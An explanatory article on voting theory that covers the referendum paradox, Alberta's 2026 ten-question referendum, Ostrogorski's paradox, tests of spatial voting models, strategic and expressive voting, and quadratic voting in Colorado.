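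Brams and colleagues also show that counting each question separately selects the package that matches the most individual answers. Building everything matches six of the nine answers in the table, while the packages that Dana, Eli and Fay voted for match only five each. A package that nobody chose can therefore be a reasonable compromise. That depends on how much each voter cares about each project and whether the projects affect one another, which the ballots don't record.

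### Twenty-eight propositions in Los Angeles County

In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions, on subjects including child care, transport and term limits. Published results give only a total for each proposition, but Brams and colleagues had images of the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, which show how each person voted across the propositions. In the county, 11 propositions passed and 17 failed, and none of these voters was on the winning side of all 28.

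The researchers say this is not very surprising. There are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so over 99% of them would have had no votes even if no two voters had cast the same ballot. If every proposition had been decided by 60% to 40%, and people's answers to different propositions were unrelated, the chance of a ballot matching all the winning answers would have been 0.6²⁸, or about one in 1.6 million. We would then expect roughly one match in the whole county. Abstentions made a match even less likely, because 7% to 16% of voters skipped each proposition. The most common ballot left all 28 blank (1.75% of voters), and the next most common voted no on everything (1.72%). Only 0.29% of voters followed all the recommendations in the Los Angeles Times.

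Smaller sets of questions are better evidence because there are enough voters to cover every combination of answers. Three of the propositions were bond issues for environmental projects. The winning combination in the county was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters chose, ranking it fifth out of eight. By comparison, 26% voted yes on all three and 25% voted no on all three.

Brams and colleagues found something similar in the US House of Representatives, which passed both President Clinton's budget and NAFTA, the North American free trade agreement, in 1993. Only 18% of members voted for both, while 36% supported only NAFTA and 32% only the budget. No Republican voted for the budget, but 75% voted for NAFTA, so the president won the two votes with different coalitions. Voting for both was the third most common of the four possible combinations, the lowest rank a winning combination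 can have.

If people's answers to different questions were unrelated, the winning package would also be the most common ballot, because voters would be more likely to choose the winning answer to each question regardless of their other answers. This didn't happen with the bonds because many people voted for or against environmental borrowing in general, leaving voters who split their answers to decide which bonds passed.

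Brams and colleagues call the bond result a hodgepodge because it favours the environment on two issues but not on the third. That may be unfair, since a majority could have good reasons to reject one badly designed bond. But so few voters chose that mixture that the result shouldn't be read as the county's considered view of how much to borrow for the environment.

Donald Saari and Katri Sieberg's 2001 article *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole* works backwards from the results of separate votes to all the sets of ballots that could have produced them. This method can show how often to expect a package that nobody supports. In the example of the clinic, the school and the road, each project had one vote against it, which could have come from any of the three people, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities. Nobody supports the whole package only if each "no" comes from a different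 person, which happens in 6 of the 27. If all 27 are equally likely, the chance is about 22%. In the other 21 cases, at least one person wanted all three projects, but the published totals would be the same.

### When one answer depends on another

A voter has separable preferences if her ranking of the possible results on any question, or group of questions, stays the same whatever happens on the others. Someone who wants a new library whether or not the town repairs its swimming pool has separable preferences over the two. If a voter's preferences aren't separable, her yes or no on one question is hard to interpret.

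Take a town that votes on the same day on a bridge and on the road leading to it. One voter gives a utility of 10 to building both, 6 to building neither, 4 to the road alone and 0 to a bridge that nobody can reach. If the road passes, she gains 6 from the bridge. If the road fails, she loses 6 from it. She has to vote before she knows, so if she thinks the road has probability p of passing, she should support the bridge when

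6p > 6(1 − p),

which means when p is more than a half. Her "no" could come from a dislike of the bridge or from pessimism about the road. Two people with identical preferences may vote in opposite ways because they read different polls.

Non-separable preferences can also make the winning package much worse. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay each want two of their town's three projects but dread the tax rise that all three would require. If each votes for their favourite pair, the ballots are the same as before and the town builds everything, which is now everyone's last choice. This couldn't happen with separable preferences, because Dana would want the clinic whatever else the town built, so she would prefer all three projects to the school and road alone.

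Separable preferences can still lead to a bad package. Suppose each of the three gets a utility of 1 from each project they support, and of 3 from avoiding the one they oppose. These preferences are separable, since no project changes the value of another. Building everything gives each person 1 + 1 = 2, while building nothing gives them 3. All three would rather build nothing, yet every project passes by two votes to one. Each person is outvoted once, by two people who gain less than that person loses, as in the dispute over the late-night bar.

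Voting on whole packages would help with both problems. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve as many packages as they like, or rank them, but concede that this becomes burdensome with more than about eight packages. Three yes-or-no questions make eight packages, and ten make 1,024. A town could instead hold its votes one after another, so that people know whether the road has passed before they decide on the bridge, but this would give influence to whoever chooses the order.

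### Alberta's ten questions

Alberta, an oil-producing province in western Canada, held a referendum on ten questions on 19 October 2026. Its premier, Danielle Smith of the United Conservative Party (UCP), first announced nine questions about immigration, voting and the constitution, and later added one about separation. The government campaigned for a yes vote on those nine, and Smith also argued for staying in Canada, according to CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026). In the official count on separation, 1,556,316 people voted to remain and 520,233 to start the process for a binding referendum on leaving (Lavallee-Koenig, *Alberta referendum official results*, 2026). The table gives the official result for every question.

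| Question | Winning answer | Share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More provincial control over immigration, to reduce it | yes | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| 2. Provincial services only for citizens, permanent residents and people with a status Alberta approves | yes | 52.5% | 70.1% |
| 3. A 12-month wait for social support for people without permanent status | yes | 53.1% | 70.3% |
| 4. A fee for people without permanent status who use health care and education | yes | 51.8% | 70.2% |
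| 5. Proof of citizenship to vote in provincial elections | yes | 58.1% | 70.4% |
| 6. Provincial governments to choose judges of the King's Bench and Appeal courts | no | 54.6% | 70.3% |
| 7. Abolish the federal Senate | no | 52.7% | 70.3% |
| 8. Let provinces leave federal programmes and keep the money | no | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| 9. Give provincial laws priority over federal ones in provincial and shared areas | no | 55.8% | 70.3% |
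| 10. Remain in Canada, or start the process for a binding referendum | remain | 74.9% | 70.4% |

Voters thus sided with the government on six questions and rejected all four of its proposals for changing the constitution.

Early reports gave a different picture. Two days after the vote, Graham (2026) wrote in *Albertans Chose Canada, But With An Asterisk* that only one of the nine proposals had failed. He also noticed that question 9 had a third fewer responses than question 1 and inferred that people had stopped voting as they worked down the list. He thought the premier had put separation tenth hoping that this decline would hurt it most.

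His figures came from a partial count. Elections Alberta's guide to the vote, *Referendum*, explains that staff would count the ballots by hand, starting with question 10 and then going from 1 to 9. Question 9 therefore had fewer responses because staff had counted fewer of its ballots. The guide also says voters would receive the separation ballot first. In the final count, question 9 had 2,057,473 valid votes, about a thousand more than question 1. Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (2026) puts turnout highest on questions 5 and 10, at 70.4%, which *Final numbers in* (Farrell, 2026) describes as the highest in a provincewide vote since at least 1975. As counting went on, more of the constitutional questions changed from yes to no, according to *Some referendum questions flip to ‘no’* (2026), a Canadian Press report.

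### How many Albertans wanted the whole result

Each question had its own ballot paper, so there are no records like the Los Angeles ballot images to show which answers came from the same person. At most 1,067,383 people gave all ten winning answers, because that is how many said yes to question 4. It is possible that nobody did. The people who said yes to question 4 and the 1,083,780 who said no to question 7 add up to less than the 2.2 million who took part, so they could have been entirely different people.

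The results by electoral district narrow the range. In each district, the number of people who gave all the winning answers cannot be greater than the number who said yes to question 4 or the number who said no to question 7, whichever is smaller. Adding up these limits gives a maximum of about 850,000 people, or 38% of those who voted, so most voters did not give all the winning answers, even though each answer had a majority. The maximum falls because the rural districts that gave the immigration proposals their largest majorities also tended to support the constitutional ones.

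The true figure may be much lower than 38%. On average, 54% of voters said yes to the first five questions and 45% said yes to the next four. Those averages are consistent with 45% of voters saying yes to all nine, 46% saying no to all nine and only 9% giving the winning mix of answers, much as the Los Angeles voters split over the environmental bonds. A similar pattern is plausible because the government asked its supporters to say yes to everything. Still, a complete absence of matching ballots, as occurred in California, is unlikely because with 1,024 possible combinations and 2.2 million voters, the average combination would have more than 2,000 supporters.

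### Rival readings of the result

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of the vote that "Albertans chose Canada", CTV News reported. Graham thought they had done so with reservations, because each of the nine proposals received more votes than a separation referendum did. All nine did in the final count, where even question 8, the least popular, had 873,059 votes in favour. So at least 350,000 people wanted Alberta to be able to leave federal programmes but did not vote for a referendum on leaving the country.

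Graham goes further and treats the nine questions as one package, which he thinks the government designed to weaken Canada. Voters accepted the parts about immigration and identity checks but refused the parts that would have moved power from Ottawa to the provinces, so it is hard to say they endorsed the package.

The immigration answers are just as open to dispute. Smith has said that immigration is a benefit but must be economically sustainable, while critics call the questions anti-immigrant dog-whistling (Farrell, 2026, *Albertans split in early returns on remaining 9 referendum questions*). Someone who worries about crowded hospitals and someone who dislikes foreigners could both vote yes on question 1. The question also combined reducing immigration, favouring economic migrants and giving Albertans priority for new jobs, so a voter who supported only one of these aims had to guess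 which mattered most.

Several of the questions also depended on one another, but voters could not make their answer to one conditional on the result of another. Question 2 would exclude some immigrants from public services, and question 4 would charge a fee to those without permanent status. Someone might support the fee as a milder alternative to exclusion but oppose having both. Someone else might want Alberta to stay in Canada if the constitution changed and to hold a separation referendum if it did not.

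Even the result on separation is hard to interpret, because the second option was to begin a legal process rather than to leave. In May 2026, the Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026) polled 800 adults on both the official question and a plain choice between staying and leaving. On the official question, 60% would vote to remain and 35% to start the process. On the plain choice, 67% would stay and 30% would leave. Some people who wanted the process would therefore have voted to stay at the end of it, perhaps because they hoped the threat would win concessions from Ottawa or thought a clear vote would settle the matter. Others may have misread the official question, which was 37 words long and which 51% found confusing. Either way, the 25% who voted to start the process in October were not all separatists. The official wording had not changed since May, so it cannot explain why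 "remain" rose from 60% in the poll to 75% in the vote. Opinion may have moved during the campaign, or the poll may have misjudged who would turn out.

### Elections of parties

A general election combines the questions, since each party offers a set of positions and voters must choose between the sets. Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian political scientist who distrusted permanent parties, wanted to replace them with temporary associations for single causes. In 1976 Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named a paradox after him. It involves five voters, two parties and three issues, and each voter supports the party he or she agrees with on more issues.

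| Voter | Taxes | Health | Policing | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | X |

Party X wins the election by three votes to two, but on each of the three issues (taxes, health and policing), three of the five voters prefer party Y's position. Y's two supporters agree with Y on everything. Each of X's three supporters agrees with X on two issues and with Y on the third, which is different for each supporter. X would therefore be wrong to claim a mandate for its policy on any of the three issues.

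The example assumes that every voter gives the three issues equal weight. If voter 1 cares more about policing than about taxes and health together, she votes for Y and Y wins. Unlike separate votes, a choice between bundles lets people act on what matters most to them. In the town where Dana, Eli and Fay each had one project they strongly opposed, a party that promised to build nothing would beat a party that promised to build everything, three votes to none. All three would be better off than if they had decided project by project. But an observer who saw only the party totals could not tell whether the winning party had the more popular positions or the support of people who felt strongly about a few issues.

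Voting on each issue separately instead of for parties would not satisfy most of the five voters either. If Y's position won on every issue, voters 1, 2 and 3 would each lose on two of the three issues. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that majority rule can leave most voters on the losing side most of the time. Carl Wagner later showed that this cannot happen if the winning answers receive, on average, at least three-quarters of the vote. If more than half of the voters each lost on more than half of the questions, the losing answers would make up more than ½ × ½, or a quarter, of all the answers given.

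In Alberta the winning answers averaged about 57% of the vote. The winning answer on separation got close to three-quarters, but the other nine won by much narrower margins, so the totals do not rule out that most Albertans were on the losing side of most of the ten questions.

Alberta is due to hold a general election in 2027, and the UCP's supporters disagree about separation. In the May poll, 64% of UCP voters wanted to start the separation process and 30% wanted to remain, although the party's leader campaigned for remaining. Whichever party wins, the result will not show whether Albertans have changed their minds about the Senate or about the citizenship check at polling stations, which 58% of them supported in October.

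## Three US national elections: inferring a voter's preferences from ballots

A party's vote total in a general election does not show what any one of its supporters wanted. Researchers can learn more if they know how the same person voted in several contests. In a US presidential year, voters choose a president and a House member on the same day, and voters in about two-thirds of states also choose a senator. Surveys of these voters let researchers test the first step from votes to a social objective, which is to infer a person's preferences from their ballots.

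### Ideal points and midpoints

Most such tests use the spatial model of voting, which the economist Anthony Downs set out in 1957. Each voter has an ideal point, the policy position she most prefers, and votes for the candidate nearest to it. If positions run along a line from left to right, a vote between two candidates shows only which side of their midpoint the voter is on.

Suppose a voter chooses a candidate at 2 over one at 8. The midpoint is 5, so her ideal point lies below 5, but it could be 4.9 or 0. In another race she chooses a candidate at 10 over one at 4, so her ideal point lies above 7. No point is both below 5 and above 7, so the two votes together refute the model for this voter.

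Either vote on its own would have fitted the model. Degan and Merlo (*Do Voters Vote Ideologically?*, 2008) prove that votes in a single election can never refute it, however many candidates stand, because every candidate is the nearest to some positions. When every race has two candidates, refuting the model generally takes more races than there are dimensions. With two dimensions, such as economic and social policy, each race divides the plane along a line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions. There are eight ways to vote in three races, so at least one fits no ideal point.

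The spatial model also assumes that a voter dislikes a policy to the left of their ideal point exactly as much as one equally far to the right. Kalandrakis (2010), in *Rationalizable voting*, drops that assumption and asks when a person's votes between pairs of options fit any concave utility function. Along a line, concavity means each further step of equal size away from the ideal point lowers the voter's utility by at least as much as the step before. If utility could take any shape, nearly every voting record would fit. The only exceptions would be records containing a cycle, such as choosing a over b, b over c and c over a, because no function can give every chosen option in a cycle a higher utility than the one it beat.

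Concavity rules out much more. If the options in any set of a person's votes are plotted on a map, at least one corner of the smallest convex shape enclosing them must be an option she did not vote for in that set. This is because a concave function is always lowest at a corner, and nobody votes for the worst option. Kalandrakis proves that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary, so if every set of votes meets it, some concave utility function fits them all.

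When the options lie along a line, it is enough to check the votes two at a time. The voter in the example faced options at 2, 4, 8 and 10 and voted for the outermost two, 2 and 10, so no concave function fits her votes. If she had instead chosen 2 over 8 and 7 over 4, the nearest-candidate model would still fail, because it would put her both below 5 and above 5.5. But her votes would pass Kalandrakis's test, because the outermost options would be 2 and 8, and she would have voted against 8. Those votes would make sense for someone whose ideal point is 7 and who finds anything further right intolerable.

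We can also use the condition to predict votes. For example, someone who chose 2 over 8 should not later choose 10 over 4. But we can learn little from it about the intensity of a voter's preferences. Kalandrakis shows that no finite set of votes can distinguish a concave utility function from one that falls on both sides of a peak, so we can't infer from votes whether a voter's losses grow faster as policy moves further from their preferred position.

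All these tests require knowing the positions of the options. Kalandrakis finds that if nobody knows them, votes impose no testable restriction on ideal points, even along a single line. An analyst could pick any ideal points for any number of voters and then place the options so that every vote fits. The analyst can do this by nesting the pairs, with the first vote between 1 and 10, the second between 2 and 9, and the third between 3 and 8. In any two of these votes, the two outermost options come from the same vote, so nobody voted for both.

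Knowing that the same option came up twice can help. Suppose one legislator chooses a over b and c over a, a second chooses b over a and a over c, and a third chooses b over a and c over a. Whichever option we put in the middle of a line, one of the three has voted for both of the others, so their votes cannot all fit on the line. With two dimensions even this restriction disappears, because the analyst can place all the options around a circle, where none lies between the others.

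Political scientists nevertheless publish precise maps of where US politicians stand. The best known, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal's NOMINATE scores, are estimated from votes in Congress. Kalandrakis's result implies that such maps get their precision partly from assumptions about the form of legislators' utility functions, since the votes alone would fit any map.

### The elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008

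Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, tested the spatial model on the US national elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008. They took individual votes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and kept the 1,549 people who had voted for president, senator and House member. NOMINATE scores gave the candidates' positions on two dimensions, economic policy (from liberal to conservative) and social issues. Candidates who had never held office had no score, so Henry and Mourifié looked at the positions of candidates from the same party and district and assigned the one that produced the fewest violations of the model.

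| Year | Voters | Voters whose three choices fit no ideal point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 602 | 28 | 4.7% |
| 2004 | 433 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 2008 | 514 | 5 | 1.0% |
| All | 1,549 | 50 | 3.2% |

The plain model predicts zeros in the third column. Henry and Mourifié then let each voter weigh the two dimensions differently, which can change the combination of votes that is impossible in a district. Since nobody observes ideal points, this model only sets an upper limit on how common each combination can be. The limit is the share of voters whose weights make that combination possible. Henry and Mourifié searched a family of bell-shaped distributions of weights for one that would keep the survey results within all these limits. They found none, and rejected the model for that family at the 99% level in all three elections.

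Degan and Merlo had found more support for the model using the same kind of data. They concluded that Americans mostly vote as the two-dimensional model predicts, since fewer than 1% of people who voted in all three races violated it in seven presidential years between 1972 and 2000. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Degan and Merlo asked how many voters the model fails to fit, while Henry and Mourifié asked whether sampling error could explain the failures. A model that allows no violations can fail Henry and Mourifié's test while fitting nearly everyone. Degan and Merlo also had more freedom to fill in missing positions, because they could use the score of any member of the same party and chamber from the same region. They note that survey errors, such as assigning a person to the wrong district, can make a ballot look inconsistent.

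A low failure rate is weak support for the model, however, because the model did only slightly better than chance on the ballots that could have refuted it. About 76% of Henry and Mourifié's voters chose the same party in all three races. Those ballots fit the model automatically if the Democrat is to the left of the Republican in each race, as was nearly always the case. Only the ballots of the 366 people who split their votes between the parties could test the model. There are six ways to split three votes, and the model rules out one of them in each district, so people who split their votes at random would choose it about 17% of the time. The actual figure was 14% (50 of 366), even though Henry and Mourifié had filled in missing positions in ways that favored the model.

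Henry and Mourifié next added candidate quality, which political scientists call valence: traits such as competence and charisma that voters can value whatever their politics. A voter's utility from a candidate is then her impression of the candidate's quality minus the squared distance between her and the candidate. This model can fit the data, but only if the impressions have a standard deviation of at least 0.13, about a fifth of the average squared distance between a Democratic and a Republican candidate. At that minimum, the economic dimension has about three times the weight of the social one. In a version where each impression is good or bad by a fixed amount, the amount required fell from 0.12 in 2000 to 0.06 in 2008.

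The better fit makes each ballot less informative. If the voter who chose 2 over 8 and 10 over 4 has an ideal point of 6, the squared distance is 16 to each candidate she chose and 4 to each one she rejected. Her votes still make sense if her impression of each candidate she chose was better than her impression of the rival by more than 12. An observer who doesn't know those impressions can no longer tell which side of either midpoint she is on.

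She may also have considered the two races together. If she expected policy to settle halfway between a president at 2 and a House majority at 10, she would expect a policy of 6, which is what she wants. Her preferences over the two races would then be nonseparable, like those of the voter who wanted a bridge only if the town also built the road. The spatial tests treat each race as a separate choice, so they would count her votes as a violation.

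### Working back from totals

Most elections record only vote totals, not how each person voted. Merlo and de Paula (2015), in *Identification and Estimation of Preference Distributions When Voters Are Ideological*, show that these totals can identify how ideal points are distributed across an electorate. Suppose 40% of voters choose a candidate at 2 over one at 8, so 40% lie below the midpoint, 5. In a similar district, 55% choose a candidate at 4 over one at 10, so 55% lie below the midpoint, 7. If the two electorates have the same distribution, 15% of voters lie between 5 and 7. With enough districts and enough variety in the candidates' positions, the method can recover the whole distribution. When positions have two or more dimensions, it also recovers the weight voters give to each.

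This assumes that everyone votes for the nearest candidate and weighs the dimensions in the same way. It also assumes that the researcher knows where the candidates stand, and that their positions vary widely between districts. Finally, it assumes that among districts with the same measured characteristics, such as income and unemployment, candidates' positions are unrelated to voters' ideal points. This last assumption is doubtful if parties adapt to local opinion in ways that the measured characteristics don't capture. For the United States, Henry and Mourifié rejected the assumption that everyone votes for the nearest candidate, and researchers cannot test it for individuals using totals from separate elections.

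Merlo and de Paula applied the method to the 1999 European Parliament elections in 693 precincts across ten countries. Voters gave European integration less than a third of the weight they gave to left-right issues, and their ideal points clustered around several peaks. When the researchers left Portugal out and predicted its vote shares, the correlation between predicted and actual shares was 0.81.

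A model can predict votes well even if its estimated ideal points are wrong. The estimates put roughly 65% of voters in a typical precinct on the right, but fewer than 40% of people in a 1999 survey placed themselves on the right half of a ten-point scale. Merlo and de Paula warn that the two scales may not match. The candidates' positions also raise doubts, since they put Nick Clegg, a strongly pro-European British Liberal Democrat, just on the anti-European side. Even perfect estimates of the ideal points would not give aggregate utility, because the method does not restrict how quickly each person's utility falls with distance from their ideal point.

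Some groups publish only their decision. In *Revealed votes*, Gomberg (2018) asks whether an outsider could infer the votes from it. His method is to compare decisions by committees with different members. Watching one committee choose from different menus does not help, because majority voting by sincere members can produce any pattern of choices between pairs. Under majority rule, if a committee rejects a proposal but approves it when Carla is added, Carla must have voted in favour. If two committees with no members in common both approve a proposal, a joint committee must also approve it.

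Colombia's Constitutional Court produces records of this kind because randomly chosen panels of three of its nine judges rule on similar complaints. The inference assumes that members vote the same way regardless of who else is on the panel. If the decisions violate the rules, the members may be voting strategically or learning from one another. A national electorate can't be compared in this way because it decides each question once, as a single body.

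### Votes meant to change the result

So far, we have assumed that people vote for the candidate they prefer. Kalandrakis keeps this assumption but notes when it can fail. A legislator who opposes a bill may vote for an amendment she dislikes because she expects the amended bill to lose. In a single vote between two options, someone who cares only about which one wins can never gain by voting for the one she likes less. With three or more candidates, she sometimes can, as Nader's supporters saw in 2000.

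Germany's 2005 election provided an unusually clear example of tactical voting. Voters cast one vote for a local member and another for a party. The death of a candidate delayed voting in one Dresden constituency by two weeks, so its voters already knew the national result. Because of a quirk in how Germany allocated seats, the Christian Democrats (CDU) would have lost a seat if they had received more than about 41,000 party votes there. Their local candidate won with about 37% of the vote, but the party received only about 24% of party votes. Some CDU supporters split their votes at any election, but many in Dresden evidently gave their party vote to another party to help their own. An observer who took those ballots at face value would have wrongly concluded that these voters preferred another party.

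It is harder to say how common this is. Earlier work had not distinguished voting strategically, which means taking account of who could win, from voting for someone other than one's favourite. Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe separated the two in *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013), a study of Japanese general elections. They estimated that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, but that only between 1.4% and 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite, because most strategic voters can do no better than vote for the candidate they like most. A ballot is therefore usually a good guide to a voter's first choice, but less so for supporters of candidates with little chance of winning.

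*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) argues that strategic voting, which most social choice theorists regard as a defect, is usually beneficial because it lets voters express how strong their preferences are, even when the ballot has no place to record this. In Lehtinen's models, strategic voting made every common voting rule he had studied more likely to elect the option with the highest aggregate utility.

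In an invented plurality election, 40 voters support A, 32 support B and 28 support C. Supporters of A and B give their favourite a utility of 1 and the others 0. C's supporters give 1 to C, s to B and 0 to A. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins. Now suppose C's supporters think B is four times as likely as C to tie with A for first place. Ignoring ties between B and C, voting for B gives them a higher expected utility than voting for C when 4s > 1, or s > 0.25.

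If s is 0.8, C's 28 supporters switch to B, who wins with 60 votes. B also has the highest aggregate utility, with 32 + 28 × 0.8 = 54.4 against 40 for A and 28 for C. If s is 0.1, they stay with C and A wins. A then has the highest aggregate utility, because B's total falls to 34.8. The outcome changes with the strength of the voters' preferences, even though their rankings stay the same.

Lehtinen takes it as obvious that how strongly voters prefer an option matters, and that the best option is the one with the highest aggregate utility. This requires comparing gains between people, which he defends on the ground that a researcher can apply the same comparison to every voting rule and so favour none of them. He assumes that voters respond both to their utilities and to their beliefs about how others will vote, and that they can do this even with incomplete information. He also assumes that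 strategic voting is reasonably common, but leaves that question to empirical research.

The example also shows where strategic voting can fail to favour the candidate with the higher total. C's supporters switch when s is above 0.25, but B has a higher total than A only when s is above about 0.29. If they had thought B only twice as likely as C to tie with A, they would have switched only when s was above 0.5, and A would have won in many cases where B had the higher total. The result therefore depends on voters' beliefs as well as their preferences. Strategic voting also reflects only how a voter rates her second choice relative to her first and last, not how much she has at stake in the whole election. It can therefore provide some information about the intensity of preferences, but not the comparison between people needed to calculate aggregate utility. If Kawai and Watanabe's figures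 are typical, so few people abandon their favourite that strategic voting would change only fairly close elections.

### Votes cast for their own sake

Unlike a shopper, who gets whatever they pick, a voter who votes for a tax cut gets one only if most other voters agree. The philosopher Loren Lomasky and the economist Geoffrey Brennan built a theory of voting on this difference in *Democracy and Decision* in 1993. Because one vote almost never decides an election, voters lose little by voting for other reasons, such as loyalty to a party, anger, or the wish to be a generous person. Lomasky and Brennan call this expressive voting and compare it to cheering at a football match, which fans do without expecting to affect the score.

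Suppose a voter would gain G if option X won, but would get satisfaction worth e from voting for Y. If her vote has probability p of being decisive, she votes for Y when e is greater than pG. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that p averaged about one in 60 million in the 2008 presidential election. Even if G were $10,000, pG would be about a sixtieth of a cent, so almost any satisfaction from voting for Y would outweigh it. The same person might choose X if the decision were hers alone.

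This arithmetic assumes that voters think only of their own gain. If a voter believes that one candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off, the total benefit is $30 billion, and a one in 60 million chance of bringing it about is worth $500. If she gives other people's gains only 1% of the weight of her own, the chance is still worth $5 to her. It may then be reasonable for her to vote in order to affect the result, but her ballot would mostly reflect her view of what is good for the country, not what she wants for herself.

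Experiments can vary p, the chance that a vote is decisive, and their results conflict. Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni reported in 2009 that people were more likely to vote for the ethical option, at a cost to themselves, when their votes were less likely to be decisive, as the theory predicts. Jean-Robert Tyran had found little support for the theory in 2004, when he asked people to vote on giving money to charity. They tended to approve the donation if they expected others to approve it. In 2014 Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad had people vote on redistributing money and found that the chance of being decisive made no difference to how much self-interest affected their votes.

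These experiments involve small sums and small groups, so they cannot establish how people vote in a national election. They suggest that many people vote much the same way whether or not their vote is likely to matter, perhaps because they rarely think about the odds. That would make ballots a better guide to preferences than Brennan and Lomasky feared. It would also weaken Lehtinen's mechanism, which depends on voters noticing when their favourite cannot win and being willing to vote for someone else.

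## Quadratic voting in Colorado and California: ballots that record strength of preference

Ordinary ballots don't record how strongly voters feel, and strategic voting only partly makes up for this. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a series of yes-or-no votes still records only which side a voter is on, as Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) point out in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*. Quadratic voting lets people cast as many votes as they like on a question but charges them v² for v votes, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Posner and Weyl (2015) proposed the method for politics in *Voting Squared*. They argued that majority rule fails to give proportional weight to people with stronger interests in a decision, and that older remedies, such as supermajority requirements, lead to problems like gridlock or corruption.

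### Why votes follow stakes

Let u be a voter's stake in a yes-or-no question, meaning how much better off she is if her side wins. Suppose she thinks each vote has the same chance p of changing the result, and that each unit of cost is worth c to her. If she buys v votes, her expected net gain is

puv − cv².

Each extra vote adds pu to her expected benefit, however many she already has, while the cost of an extra vote rises as 2cv. She does best to stop when the two are equal, which gives

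v = pu/2c.

If p and c are the same for everyone, someone with five times the stake buys five times as many votes. In the example of the three neighbours deciding on a late-night bar, two would gain 1 each and the third would lose 5. If a stake of 1 buys one vote, the bar loses under quadratic voting by five votes to two. If the third neighbour would lose only 0.5, the bar wins by 2 to 0.5. The margins, −3 and +1.5, equal the changes in aggregate utility, which an ordinary ballot could not show.

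Other pricing rules do not lead people to buy votes in proportion to their stake. At a flat price per vote, anyone who expected a vote to be worth more than its price would buy as many as possible, and everyone else would buy none. If v votes cost v³, someone with nine times the stake would buy only three times as many votes.

Economists had been looking for ways to get people to report honestly what a public decision was worth to them. In *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, Zeckhauser (1973) described a system that always reveals voters' first choices by drawing one ballot at random and electing whoever it names. Nobody gains by naming anyone but their favourite, but the draw ignores all the other ballots. He concluded that systems which elicit true preferences produce inefficient outcomes. Around 1980, he and Aanund Hylland turned to measuring the strength of preferences.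 Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, credit them with the first version of the argument that only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to stakes. Hylland and Zeckhauser's mechanism chose the amounts of several public goods without money payments, using repeated rounds that they conjectured would converge on the best outcome.

Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace the idea further back, to William Vickrey's 1961 auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The winner therefore pays what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it. Quadratic voting applies the same principle, that people should bear the costs their choices impose on others.

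Lalley and Weyl prove that the assumption that everyone has the same p is false. If one side is well ahead, someone on the losing side with an extreme stake may gain by buying enough votes to overturn the result alone. But the chance that an electorate contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size, and p is nearly the same for most other voters. As the electorate grows, the expected loss of aggregate utility therefore approaches zero as a share of what is at stake. For this proof, Lalley and Weyl assume that people's stakes are independent, that everyone knows how stakes are distributed, and that voters calculate correctly.

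Real voters may not buy votes in proportion to their stakes. Someone who thinks each of her votes is ten times as likely to matter as her neighbour thinks his are will buy ten times as many, even if their stakes are equal. In a large election, expressive motives can also outweigh the stakes. If the first vote costs $1, a voter with the $10,000 stake and one in 60 million chance from the earlier example of expressive voting should buy less than a ten-thousandth of a vote. If she also gets one cent's worth of satisfaction from each vote she casts for her side, she should buy about 60 times as many, so her purchase mostly measures how much she enjoys supporting her side.

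### Colorado's spending bills

In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried a version of quadratic voting that used tokens instead of money. There was $40 million available for more than 100 bills with a total cost of over $120 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). The year before, Chris Hansen, an economic geographer who later chaired the House Appropriations Committee, had arranged for each Democrat to vote for 15 bills, which produced what he called a "big blob" of bills with similar support.

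Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* describes the new design, which gave each of the 41 Democrats 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. A member could cast ten votes for one bill, five votes for each of four, or one vote for each of a hundred. Nobody spent all their tokens on one bill, and many members spread their votes widely because a first vote took only one token. A bill on equal pay for women won by a wide margin.

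Hansen said the results gave "a better signal with less noise", although he thought many of the bills would have received money under any procedure. Clear winners are useful to a committee chairman, but they do not show that votes reflected how much members cared about each bill, because nobody measured that separately. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills that year instead. Rachel Zenzinger, who was in charge of appropriations there, thought ranking was a simpler way to reach a similar outcome.

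Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds, received relatively few votes. Hansen said this was because members knew the bills would go ahead anyway and did not want to waste tokens on them. The formula predicts this behavior, since p is zero when a vote has no chance of mattering, and a member should then buy no votes, however large her stake. Anyone who read the totals as a direct measure of intensity would have concluded that the caucus cared little about these bills.

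*Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, by RadicalxChange, the foundation that helped run the polls, says that Democrats in both chambers used the method from 2021 to 2023 and that Senate Republicans joined them in 2022. The polls were anonymous, which Hansen hoped would reduce the pressure of lobbying. But in January 2024, a Denver District Court judge ruled in *Order re* that the anonymous polls broke Colorado's open meetings law, since the public is entitled to know how legislators vote. The judge did not object to quadratic voting itself.

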